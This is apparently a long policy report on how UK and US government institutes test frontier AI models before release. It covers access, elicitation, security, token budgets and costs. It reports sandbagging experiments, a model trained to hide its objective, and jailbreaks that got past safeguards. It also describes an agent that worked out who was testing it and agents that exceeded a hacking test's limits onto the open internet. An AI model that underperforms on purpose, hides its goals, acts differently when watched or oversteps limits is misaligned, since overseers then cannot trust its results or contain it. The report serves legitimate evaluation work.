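However, reasoning text is an incomplete record of what produces an answer. In a 2025 experiment, researchers at Anthropic added hints to test questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model's reasoning mentioned it only about a quarter of the time. Models have changed a great deal since then, but a tester would be unwise to assume that the newest model's reasoning is complete.

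### Permission to train the model further

Testers can also fine-tune a model, which means continuing its training on their own examples. This helps them find out whether the model lacks an ability or just isn't showing it. A capable model that sandbags, or deliberately underperforms on a test, could look harmless to anyone who only asks it questions.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, describes a contest that AISI staged to see how well testers could detect sandbagging. One team prepared five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions. A second team tried to identify these by questioning the models, examining their internals and training them further, but could not do so reliably. Questioning failed because the sandbagging models convincingly imitated a weaker model. Further training consistently restored their full performance,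 and a single correct example of the task was enough.

The same training sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. That uncertainty matters less to a government that mainly wants to know the most a model can do, because the score after training is closer to that limit in either case.

Neither company's 2025 account mentions letting AISI or CAISI fine-tune a model or inspect its weights. The institutes can do both with open-weight models, but they can't assume the results would hold for a stronger closed model.

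### Inspection of internal activity and weights

A tester with white-box access can read a model's weights and also its activations, which are the numbers the model computes as it processes a particular text. With the weights, the tester can calculate how small changes to an input would alter the output, and use the results to search for successful attacks instead of guessing. Researchers also look for patterns in the activations that correspond to particular ideas, hoping to learn what the model's answers and reasoning text leave out.

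In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested how much access to a model's weights and training data helps investigators find a hidden objective. They trained a model to do whatever the automated scorers used in AI training would rate highly, even when the result was bad for the user, and to conceal this aim. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams that had the weights and training data identified it, while the fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

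The successful teams could search the training data as well as the model, so access to the weights may explain only part of their success. In AISI's sandbagging contest, methods based on internals looked promising at first but then wrongly flagged models that were not sandbagging. The case for giving government testers white-box access is therefore weaker than the case for giving them helpful-only models or fine-tuning, which have more obvious benefits.

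### Documents and data about training and internal use

Some questions about AI risk, such as how much AI is speeding up a developer's own research, can't be answered by testing a model. A tester could measure how well a model writes code and still not know how quickly the developer's next models are improving, or why.

METR investigated this question at Anthropic between August 12 and October 29, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal figures on benchmark results, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. It took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analyzing the data.

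The main measurement tracked Anthropic's progress on an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analyzing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

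An outsider could have estimated part of this trend from released models, but company data allowed METR to investigate the cause. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively estimated that help from AI accounted for about 80% of it. Because METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's unreleased models, it relied mostly on records and interviews.

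The documents also let METR compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in its public risk report in August that the speed-up from AI was "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The public statement may have been accurate, but it gave readers the wrong impression.

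In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. An earlier review by METR, published in May 2026, found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it used a staff survey that METR considered too small and poorly framed to provide much evidence about risk.

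Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's work. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the important kinds of evidence it could not discuss, but readers have to trust METR about much of what was withheld. AP (2026) summarized the finding as Anthropic developing its systems "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier, a broader claim than METR's conclusion about well-specified tasks.

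These redactions weaken the claim that access keeps standards experts up to date. Cotra (2026) had warned in September, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgment, because researchers have no settled way to measure the risk of losing control of AI. METR's staff learned a great deal, but someone drafting a standard for measuring research acceleration can read their conclusion without being able to examine most of the evidence for it.

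### The security objection

Every outsider with access gives thieves another way to reach a developer's models and secrets. Weights are a particular worry because a developer can't take back a stolen copy. In 2023, Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model, and the weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys in March and used up a substantial amount of credit on public models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near misses and spent more on security afterward.

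Hurel and colleagues tried to set out these dangers systematically. They drew on 39 experts, including people from developers, evaluators and governments, and on three workshops in late 2025. The result is the Access–Risk Matrix, a grid with types of access down the side and types of harm across the top. A high rating means that the harm would be much more difficult to cause without that type of access. A medium rating means that the access makes the harm meaningfully easier, and a low rating means that it contributes little. These are some of the ratings, with a dash where the matrix gives none:

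| Type of access | Theft of the model | Copying the know-how | Tampering with the model | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | medium | low | – | high | low |
| Reading the internals | high | medium | – | medium | high |
| Changing the internals | medium | – | high | high | medium |
| Training data | – | high | medium | low | high |
| Evaluation data and results | – | medium | low | medium | high |
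| Computing infrastructure | medium | low | medium | low | medium |

The full matrix also covers stolen passwords and keys, accounts that stay open after the work has ended, and the use of a model to cause harm in the world. Hurel and colleagues consider permission to change a model's internals the most dangerous type of access overall, and queries and evaluation results the least dangerous.

The ratings are expert judgments, and Hurel and colleagues admit that some of the threats are hypothetical. Google paid for the project. The paper deals with private evaluators, not government regulators, though a government institute would face most of the same threats.

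Some of the ratings are weak arguments against privileged access. Queries get a high rating for bypassing safeguards, for example, but any customer can already try that. Customers can also steal part of a model's ability through distillation, which means training another model on large numbers of its answers. OpenAI said in 2025 that DeepSeek might have done this to its models. Evaluation results deserve more attention than their low overall ranking suggests, because an institute that tests safeguards well will produce reports on how to defeat them, which would be very useful to a criminal.

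### Protecting the weights and the secrets

Casper and colleagues had already proposed combining technical, physical and legal protections to prevent theft. A tester can fine-tune a model or examine its activations through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers, or can work in a secure room on the developer's premises. Contracts can include penalties for misuse. The LLaMA leak is a good argument against handing out copies of a model, but a much weaker one against these forms of access.

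Hurel and colleagues add a long list of precautions:

- **Technical:** Developers can provide computing environments that don't let users export anything, require hardware security keys and make logins expire automatically.
- **Procedural:** Both sides can screen staff, limit access to what a particular test needs, and review logs of each session.
- **Contractual:** Agreements can require testers to destroy data afterward, report any breach and pass a security assessment before they start.

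The developer is responsible for all the technical measures. If it hosts a test and logs every session, it can see what the testers are looking for and could train its next model to do well on the test. CAISI would then have trouble keeping its private tests private. Building a secure environment also takes engineers' time, which gives a reluctant company another reason to refuse.

Trade secrets are harder to protect than weights, because a tester who has learned how a company trains its models can't unlearn it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists compute and training information among the things the company will not make public. Instead, Anthropic has begun to give a METR team "employee-like access" and lets the team publish conclusions. The company thinks evaluators should not own its shares, which would remove one motive for going easy on it. Governments already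 employ people with security clearances and run secure buildings, which helps them protect secrets, but they also attract more attention from foreign spies.

A company can also use secrecy to hide something embarrassing. METR's terms with Anthropic offer some protection, because they allow METR to tell readers when Anthropic has redacted something and whether an important finding depended on the redacted material. Whether government testers can be equally open depends on the confidentiality clauses in their agreements with developers.

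## How a test before release runs, and what testers have learned

UK AISI makes many of its decisions about a pre-deployment test before it sees the model. Testers often have access for only a short time, so the institute does what it can in advance and saves that time for work that needs the model. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which UK AISI published in October 2024, is the fullest public description of the procedure. Some of it describes how the institute hoped to work, but two tests in late 2024 followed much of the procedure.

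### From preparation to publication

The AI Security Institute (AISI) picks models to test that are likely to match or beat the best existing ones, using training compute as a rough guide. By then it has already built its test tasks, work that took thousands of hours in the institute's first year. Before each test, staff write down and review the tasks, the scoring method, the baselines (scores from people or earlier models, for comparison) and the kinds of claims the final report will make. AISI calls this preregistration, the scientific term for fixing an experiment's plan before seeing any results. Staff leave only the final prompts and settings open, because the best ones differ from model to model.

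The developer then offers a version of the model close to the one it intends to release. AISI also asks for a helpful-only version, control over the safeguards and permission to fine-tune. It wants regular meetings with the developer's own testers, who know how to get good results from the model and can share their findings for comparison. For security, AISI gives each company and each test a code name, and only people on a named list see the details. It would also like developers to promise not to log its tests. AISI doesn't say how long these arrangements typically last.

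Once access begins, the testers have to get the model working in their own software. Many of the tests treat the model as an agent, which means that it takes a series of actions instead of just answering a question. US AISI and UK AISI (2024), as the two institutes then called themselves, used a simple loop:

1. The software sends the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of everything the model has done so far.
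2. The model replies with a proposed action, such as a command to type.
3. The software carries out the action on an isolated virtual computer and adds the result to the record.
4. The loop repeats until the model solves the task or runs out of steps.

A model can fail in this loop because the task is too hard or because it keeps writing its commands in the wrong format. To tell these apart, testers first run the model on practice tasks, read what it did, and improve the prompts and tools. This is the main part of elicitation. They keep the practice tasks separate from the scored ones because tuning the prompts and tools on the scored tasks would make the scores too high.

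The testers then run the full set. An attacker who can easily check whether an attack has worked can keep trying until it does, so testers often report a score called Pass@10. This is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in ten attempts, while Pass@1 is the average success rate of a single attempt. If a model has a 10% chance of solving each task in a single attempt, and its attempts are independent, its Pass@1 is 10% but its Pass@10 is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

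Baselines help testers decide whether a score is alarming. A new model probably adds little danger if it does no better than one that has been on sale for months without causing much harm. Human scores show whether the model could replace an expert or only a beginner.

AISI starts with quick automated tests and adds slower ones if the results are surprising or worrying. In 2024 it described three tiers:

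| Tier | Work | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests in many areas | A few days, or 1–2 weeks with checking and reporting |
| Standard | Elicitation tailored to the model, new attacks on safeguards, some probing by experts | 1–2 weeks |
| Elevated | Extensive probing by experts, sometimes experiments with human participants | Several weeks |

Testing a model at all three tiers could take more than a month. AISI called the tiers a work in progress and did not know how often a light test would miss something a heavier one would catch.

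The testers report to the developer, ideally before the release. The developer may then strengthen its safeguards, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025, but neither institute can stop a release. In 2024 the institutes refused to say whether the models they had tested were safe to release, because their tests had covered only a few areas of risk.

The public learns the results later, if at all. The institutes published their findings on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet four weeks after its release, and on OpenAI's o1 after 13 days. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024), published on the day of the release, mentions the government tests but leaves out their results.

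### The joint tests of late 2024

Both models are long out of date, but the institutes published their methods in unusual detail. They tested Sonnet on biology, hacking, software and AI development, and the strength of its safeguards. The o1 test covered the same areas except safeguards. These are the main scores, in percent, from US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*:

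| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges (US) | 32.5 | 35 | 45 | 35 |
| Apprentice-level hacking tasks (UK) | 36 | 29 | 36 | 46 |
| Improving machine-learning models (US) | 57 | 48 | 48 | 49 |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66 | 64 | 50 | 67 |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47 | 35 | 57 | 58 |

The two institutes' hacking tests gave opposite results for both models. Sonnet did slightly worse than the best older model on the American tasks but better on the British ones, while o1 did better on the American tasks but worse on the British ones. If a government had only one of these institutes, its impression of each model would have depended on which one it had.

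Most of the disagreement could easily be chance. The institutes calculated each score's standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the results across tasks by roughly the square root of the number of tasks. With 40 tasks, o1's score of 45% had a standard error of 8 percentage points. The British test had 13 apprentice-level tasks, so each task was worth almost 8 points. Sonnet scored 36% at this level when it was the new model and 46% when it was the comparison for o1. A change in the agent software, a slightly different version of Sonnet or chance could explain the difference.

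The o1 result on the American tasks is slightly more reliable than its standard error suggests. o1 solved every challenge that any other model solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them did. Its success rate on a single attempt (Pass@1) was 34.5%, and on the challenges it solved at least once, it succeeded in about three out of four attempts.

Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic submitted models for testing but objected that the British and American institutes used different methods. Their objection is fair, but two different tests have an advantage, because one may catch something the other misses.

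The o1 test had a more basic problem, because OpenAI supplied an early version that often made mistakes when calling tools or formatting its answers, and that lacked some of the safeguards planned for release. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) changed the prompts, helped the agent recover from errors and ran the full set of tests. Some problems remained, so they went back to the practice tasks, made more changes and ran everything again. They warned that a version better at using tools might score higher, and they made no claims about any other version of o1. o1's low score in software engineering may therefore reflect the early version's faults more than the ability of the released model.

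The biology results show why elicitation matters. The American institute gave Sonnet multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research from a public set of 1,967. Without tools, the model did significantly worse than PhD-level experts in every category except reading tables from research papers. With access to biology software, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences, so testing it only without tools would have understated its ability on those questions. The British institute also tested biology but did not publish its results.

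To test the safeguards, the American testers tried jailbreaks that were already public, most of which worked on Sonnet. The British testers also used private jailbreaks and routinely got past the safeguards. On the day Anthropic released the model, anyone could have discovered that the public jailbreaks worked, but finding out earlier gave Anthropic a chance to respond.

Neither test showed a large gain in capability. The American tests used public tasks, so an outsider with some skill and a customer account could have repeated most of them soon after the release. The institutes mostly gained testing practice that they soon needed.

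### Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

In 2024, the American institute stopped each attempt at a hacking challenge after 100 messages, and only two of the 47 tasks used by the British institute, AISI, needed expert skill. AISI had to make its tests much longer and harder before they could measure the models of 2026. *That Mythos moment*, a commentary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, notes that AISI had early access to Mythos Preview and could compare it with models it had tested since 2023. The comparison goes back to 2023 only on the easier tasks, as AISI's published results on the harder ones start with models from August 2025.

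For UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, testers first gave the model a set of separate puzzles. In each one, it had to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text, known as a flag. It had about five attempts at each of the harder puzzles, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time at the expert level, where no model had solved any puzzle before April 2025.

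Puzzles test one skill at a time, but a real attack requires many in a row, so AISI also used "The Last Ones", its simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The steps run from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

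Counting the steps was a good decision. If AISI had recorded only successes and failures, Opus 4.6 would have scored zero, and Mythos Preview's result would have seemed sudden. AISI had argued in 2024 that a test should show how close a model is to a dangerous ability, for example by giving partial credit.

A second simulation, "Cooling Tower", was meant to test attacks on industrial equipment. Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office systems that came first, so its failure revealed little about what it could do to the equipment itself.

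These results were soon out of date. In mid-May, Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that the newer checkpoint, which solved Cooling Tower, also finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are too few to be sure that the model had become twice as good at The Last Ones, so its success at Cooling Tower is more convincing evidence of progress.

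Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that some people thought the alarm over Mythos Preview was exaggerated, arguing that GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of hacking benchmarks. AISI's tests partly support them, because within weeks GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish one of AISI's simulations. But that mostly shows that Anthropic's lead was short, and it doesn't make the ability any less dangerous.

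A better reason for caution is that AISI's undefended networks were easy targets. The model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and the testers gave it access to the network and told it to attack. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended company networks once it was inside, but could not say how the model would do against good defenses. AISI planned to build simulations with active defenders, partly because undefended networks would soon be too easy to separate the best models from the rest.

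### What the programs have built

By December 2025, AISI had tested more than 30 frontier models. Its Frontier AI Trends Report, published that month, drew on two years of results. The best models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level hacking tasks at the end of 2023 and about half two years later. On a set of tasks that a model would need to complete to copy itself across the internet, the best score rose from under 5% to over 60%. AISI could detect these trends because it kept running comparable tests on new models.

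Other findings required experiments with people. In one, non-experts tried to write a laboratory procedure for recovering a virus. Those who could use frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable one (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9) compared with those who had only the internet. Such experiments take too long for most tests before a release. AISI uses them to find out which scores on its quick automated tests should cause concern, so an experiment on an old model can improve the test of a new one.

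In AISI's tests of safeguards, an expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for one leading model, using a weakness that was already public. For another model, released six months later, this took more than seven hours and a new method of attack. This compares only two models, and AISI found that others were still easy to break, especially outside biology. More capable models were not reliably better protected. In data from a public competition, differences in capability explained only about 10% of the differences in how well models resisted attack. Protection seemed to depend mainly on how much work the developer had put into it.

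It is hard to tell how much of this knowledge came from early access. AISI says it saw some models before release, or with different safeguards from the public version, but does not name the models behind its results. The trends in capability would probably look much the same if AISI had received every model on the day of its release. The work on safeguards relied more on privileged access, because testers need to know how a similar model answers without safeguards to judge whether a jailbreak draws out the model's full knowledge.

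The British government uses the results in practice. In *Our 2025 year in review*, Beaumont (2025) listed briefings and exercises that AISI had run to prepare national security officials for new capabilities. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), the findings also inform regular discussions with AI companies. These are the government's own accounts, and they don't measure how much officials' decisions improved.

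CAISI has published less about what it learned. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some on leading models that were still unreleased. This does not show that CAISI had more experience than AISI, because the American figure counts evaluations, including some done after release, while the British one counts models. A quick check may also count as much as a month's work.

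CAISI's main advantage may be the experts it can call on. It runs the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which brings together specialists from across the government. They give CAISI regular feedback, and evaluators from other agencies can join its tests. In the o1 test, specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read records of the model's hacking attempts and judged how realistic the tasks were. Experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology.

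Someone who knows how real attackers work can tell whether a model's answer would help them, which a machine-learning researcher often can't. Much of that knowledge is secret, so CAISI's agreements with developers also allow testing in classified settings. This should make the tests more realistic, but people without a security clearance can learn little from the results. That is a minor drawback for national security officials, but a standards expert outside government may never hear about the most useful tests.

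### Limits of short tests

A short test is much better at proving that a model can do something than that it can't. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes a successful test as a lower bound on what the model can do. If the model fails, the testers may not have found the right prompt or tool.

To measure how much difference more work can make, AISI staff spent two weeks improving the agent software around a leading model, using separate practice tasks. The model's success rate on hacking tasks rose by almost 10 percentage points, and the improved agent needed only about 13% as many tokens to reach a success rate of 25%. But two weeks is as long as an entire standard test in AISI's 2024 plan, and this effort covered one model and one subject. After the o1 test, AISI said it had not had time to find the upper limit of the model's hacking ability.

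Even with more time, testers may lack other resources. AISI acknowledged in its Trends Report that it often could not fine-tune models, did not give models as much computing time as they could use, and did not always build special software for them. Its published scores are therefore probably too low. Users have months after a release to discover better methods, so a model may prove more dangerous than it appeared in the test, even if nobody changes it.

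AISI has considered starting earlier, with a "proxy" version that resembles the final model. Developers sometimes share such versions. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* mentions tests on a pre-release snapshot of Anthropic's Opus 4.5. However, the developer may keep changing the model after testing starts. The faulty early version of o1 and the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview show how much versions can differ, and AISI considers it an unsolved question how similar a proxy must be. A sensible compromise would be to do the slow work on the proxy and repeat the quick automated tests on the final version.

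Testing can continue after release, when there is no deadline. The two institutes planned to do this in 2024. It is probably the best way to find a model's upper limit, though the results come too late to influence the release.

More time does not help if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. AISI used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 records of its past tests for signs of sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly. The monitor could only read what the models wrote. It found no output about sandbagging, but in a few cases a model detected the test and acted differently.

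It is difficult to hide a test from the model being tested. In April 2026 AISI described placing an open-source agent called OpenClaw inside one of its isolated test environments. The researchers had tried to conceal where the agent was, but it identified AISI by name, worked out who one of its human operators was and reconstructed part of the institute's research history. This is a serious problem for tests of whether a model will behave well when nobody is watching, but it matters less for a hacking test, as long as the model is trying to succeed.

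Models can also pursue a test's goal too aggressively. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes agents that went beyond the limits of a hacking test and acted on the open internet, so testers now also have to contain the models they are measuring.

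## Computing power: what testing costs and who pays

How much compute a good test needs, and who has to supply it, depends on what the testers are trying to learn.

### Three uses of compute

A test of a closed frontier model runs mostly on the developer's own servers, and somebody pays for each token. The government needs only ordinary servers, to run the virtual computers that the AI agents use. Experts depend on this computing power to find out what the newest models can do or whether their safeguards hold.

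To test an open-weight model, the government has to get its own processors. CAISI has used high-end Nvidia chips in the cloud, and early in 2026 NIST looked for companies to host models on contract. Hansen reports in *NIST Seeks Industry to Host AI Models for National Security Reviews* that NIST wanted these companies to set up newly released models quickly and keep none of the test data. The model's developer can't watch tests run this way. Skill at fine-tuning models and examining their activations depends mostly on this kind of compute.

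The third use is training models to study training. AISI has done some of this on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol. One project, with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested how easily someone could corrupt a model by planting documents in its training data. According to the University of Bristol's *One year of Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer*, a few hundred documents were enough, far fewer than the researchers had expected. Another project examined how descriptions of AI in the training data affect a model's later behavior. Researchers have to change the training data and see what happens to settle such questions, which they can't do by querying a finished model. For a standards expert drafting guidance on training data, this work is probably more useful than access to an unreleased model.

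### How scores grow with the token budget

AI agents use a lot of tokens because the software sends the model the whole record of the work so far at every step. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens to the record. After 100 steps, the record is 100,000 tokens long, but the model has processed about 5 million tokens in total.

Longer tasks need more computing power. *More compute, more capability*, published by AISI in July 2026, reports the fewest tokens any model needed to solve each of 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks. A task that takes a person ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens. Testers usually cap the tokens per attempt to control costs, and this cuts off the longest tasks first. No model finished "The Last Ones", AISI's 20-hour simulated attack, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

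Token limits used to matter less, because older models got stuck early and wasted any extra tokens. For AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the institute and Irregular gave models from November 2025 and earlier much larger token budgets than usual. In AISI's half of the experiment, each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when AISI raised the limit from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Each further gain of the same size therefore costs testers twice as much as the last.

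The token budget also affects AISI's estimates of time horizons. The best models had a horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per attempt and about 14 hours with 50 million. The second figure is rough, because the longest task in AISI's set that spring would have taken an expert only 12 hours. If it is close to right, a tester with the newest model and the smaller budget would underestimate the model's horizon by a factor of seven. At AISI's February doubling time of 4.7 months, a tester with the larger budget would be that far off only if their model were 13 months out of date.

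Estimates of the speed of progress also rise with the token budget, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend is about 60% steeper at the higher budget, enough to shorten a four-month doubling time to two and a half months.

Compute matters much less in some other fields. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models far more tokens than usual on five public benchmarks, with ten attempts at each task. These are the average gains from raising the usual limit:

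| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
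| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath result is uncertain because the test had only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models. The software gains are small mainly because the usual limits are already high. On HealthBench, by contrast, every model stopped improving within the usual budget, which is small. AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program.

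In half of the attempts, the model got feedback on whether each answer was right, so it could keep trying until it succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, the average gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. Hackers often get such feedback, unlike students in an exam, because an attack usually either works or doesn't. All ten models that AISI tested on its separate hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens.

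CAISI has used much lower token limits than AISI. It allowed DeepSeek V4 Pro between 500,000 and 1 million tokens per task, though the two bodies' limits are not directly comparable because CAISI weights tokens in its own way. CAISI lists the token budget among the likely reasons its scores on one software benchmark tend to be lower than other testers'. A low limit may also have made DeepSeek's model look closer to the best American models than it was, if those models would have gained more from extra tokens.

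### The bill for one model

A simple formula gives the cost of the tokens for a test:

cost = tasks × attempts per task × tokens per attempt × price per token

A hypothetical test with 100 tasks, 10 attempts at each and 10 million tokens per attempt would use 10 billion tokens. At $10 per million tokens, it would cost $100,000 for one model. With 100 million tokens per attempt, it would cost $1 million. CAISSI's allocation is $10 million a year, so the smaller test would use 1% of it and the larger one 10%. Forty of the larger tests, roughly the number of evaluations that NIST had counted by May 2026, would use four years of the allocation.

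These inputs are illustrative, and the assumed token price is far higher than in most agent tests. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, an attempt cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, so even an attempt that used all 50 million cost less than $1.20 per million. One reason is that most of the tokens are earlier text that the model processes again, and developers charge much less for these. CAISI lists DeepSeek V4 Pro's prices as $3.48 per million tokens of output and about 1.5 cents per million tokens of stored input.

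The hacking test in the study by McFadyen and colleagues had 71 tasks and five attempts at each, or 355 attempts. If every attempt had used its full 50 million tokens, at $10 per million, testing each model would have cost $177,500. At AISI's actual average of $10 per attempt, it would have cost about $3,600.

Other tests vary enormously in price. Most of these figures come from Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a survey of published costs:

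| Test | Published cost | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard: 9 models on 9 benchmarks, 21,730 attempts | about $40,000 | about $2 |
| GAIA: one agent on a set of general assistant tasks | $8 to $2,829 | – |
| PaperBench: one agent trying to reproduce 20 research papers | about $9,500 | about $475 |
| AISI's hacking tasks, up to 50 million tokens | – | about $10 on average, under $60 at most |
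| Irregular's hacking tasks, up to 1,000 steps | – | under $1 to nearly $100 |

Spending more doesn't reliably produce a better result, and knowing how to build a good agent can help a team more than a larger budget would. In one comparison on a web-browsing benchmark, an agent that cost $1,577 to test got 40% of the tasks right, while another, using a different model, cost $171 and got 42%.

Irregular suggests measuring cost per success, which is the cost of all the attempts divided by the number that succeeded. This cost is high when the token limit is very low, because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the limit rises, then climbs again once most of the extra tokens go to attempts that would fail anyway. The limit with the lowest cost per success is a sensible choice for a tester with little money. Officials can also use that lowest cost as a rough estimate of what the same attack would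 cost a criminal.

Staff currently cost much more than tokens. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, estimated that the American center would need $84 million a year to do everything the administration has asked of it. IFP put compute at 8% of the cost of staff and overheads, or a little under $6 million. It also put the full cost of one technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so the illustrative $100,000 test costs about as much as one engineer for three and a half months.

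Tokens could make up a larger share of testing costs as tasks get longer. On MirrorCode, an Epoch AI benchmark in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, one recent model used up to a billion tokens on work that would take an engineer weeks. At $1.20 per million tokens, a billion-token attempt would cost $1,200, and a thousand such attempts would cost $1.2 million. A million dollars per test is therefore a reasonable guess for the next few years, unless token prices fall as fast as tasks grow.

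### What fewer attempts do to certainty

Testers can save money by making fewer attempts, but the results become less certain. If a model succeeds in a share *p* of *n* independent attempts, the standard error of that share is √(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*). For a model that succeeds 30% of the time, the standard error is about 14 percentage points with 10 attempts, 7 points with 40 and 5 points with 100. Halving the error takes four times as many attempts and costs four times as much.

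The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that Kimi K3 completed the attack in The Last Ones once in ten attempts, each with a limit of 100 million tokens. Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. The standard error is 9.5 points, almost as large as the 10% success rate, and a more exact calculation gives a 95% confidence interval from below 1% to above 40%. With 100 attempts, the standard error would be 3 points. AISI calculated that one such attack with Opus cost $85. At that price, ten attempts would cost $850 and a hundred would cost $8,500, which is a modest amount to spend on finding out whether a dangerous result was a fluke.

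The formula fails when a model never succeeds, because it then gives a standard error of zero. A model with a true success rate of 10% would fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time, so testers who stop after ten failures could easily miss a real ability.

Extra attempts also can't make up for a shortage of tasks. With a thousand attempts at 100 tasks, testers can measure fairly precisely how the model does on those tasks, but they learn less about how it would do on similar ones, which depends more on the number of tasks tested. In its guidance document AI 800-3, NIST argues that evaluators should state which statistical model they use to analyze their results. That would make it harder to hide any confusion between performance on the tested tasks and performance on similar ones.

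Testers can also save money by stopping tests early. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes a free program, optstop, that ends part of a test once the result for that part is precise enough or further attempts no longer change it. In trials, it cut the number of planned attempts by 57% to 97% with almost no effect on the scores. But those trials used public benchmarks, such as school-style mathematics and science questions, and there is less to cut from a test that already makes few attempts. AISI also designed the program to collect more data when success seems very rare, because a single success may be the most important result of the test.

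### What each government has

AISI has priority access to the AI Research Resource, Britain's network of public AI supercomputers. *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament, listed about 5,448 Nvidia chips in Isambard-AI and 1,024 Intel chips in Dawn, a smaller machine in Cambridge. Neither number had changed since July 2025. The government plans to spend up to £2 billion on public compute by 2030, which would pay for a new supercomputer in Edinburgh and make the AI Research Resource twenty times larger.

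Priority access is valuable because other researchers want the same machines. Close to 4,000 people used Isambard-AI in its first year, and every call for applications attracted more requests than it could handle. But AISI can't run Claude or GPT on Isambard-AI unless their developers provide the weights. The supercomputer is useful for training experiments and open-weight models, and the center that runs it is preparing a service to run models for many users at once.

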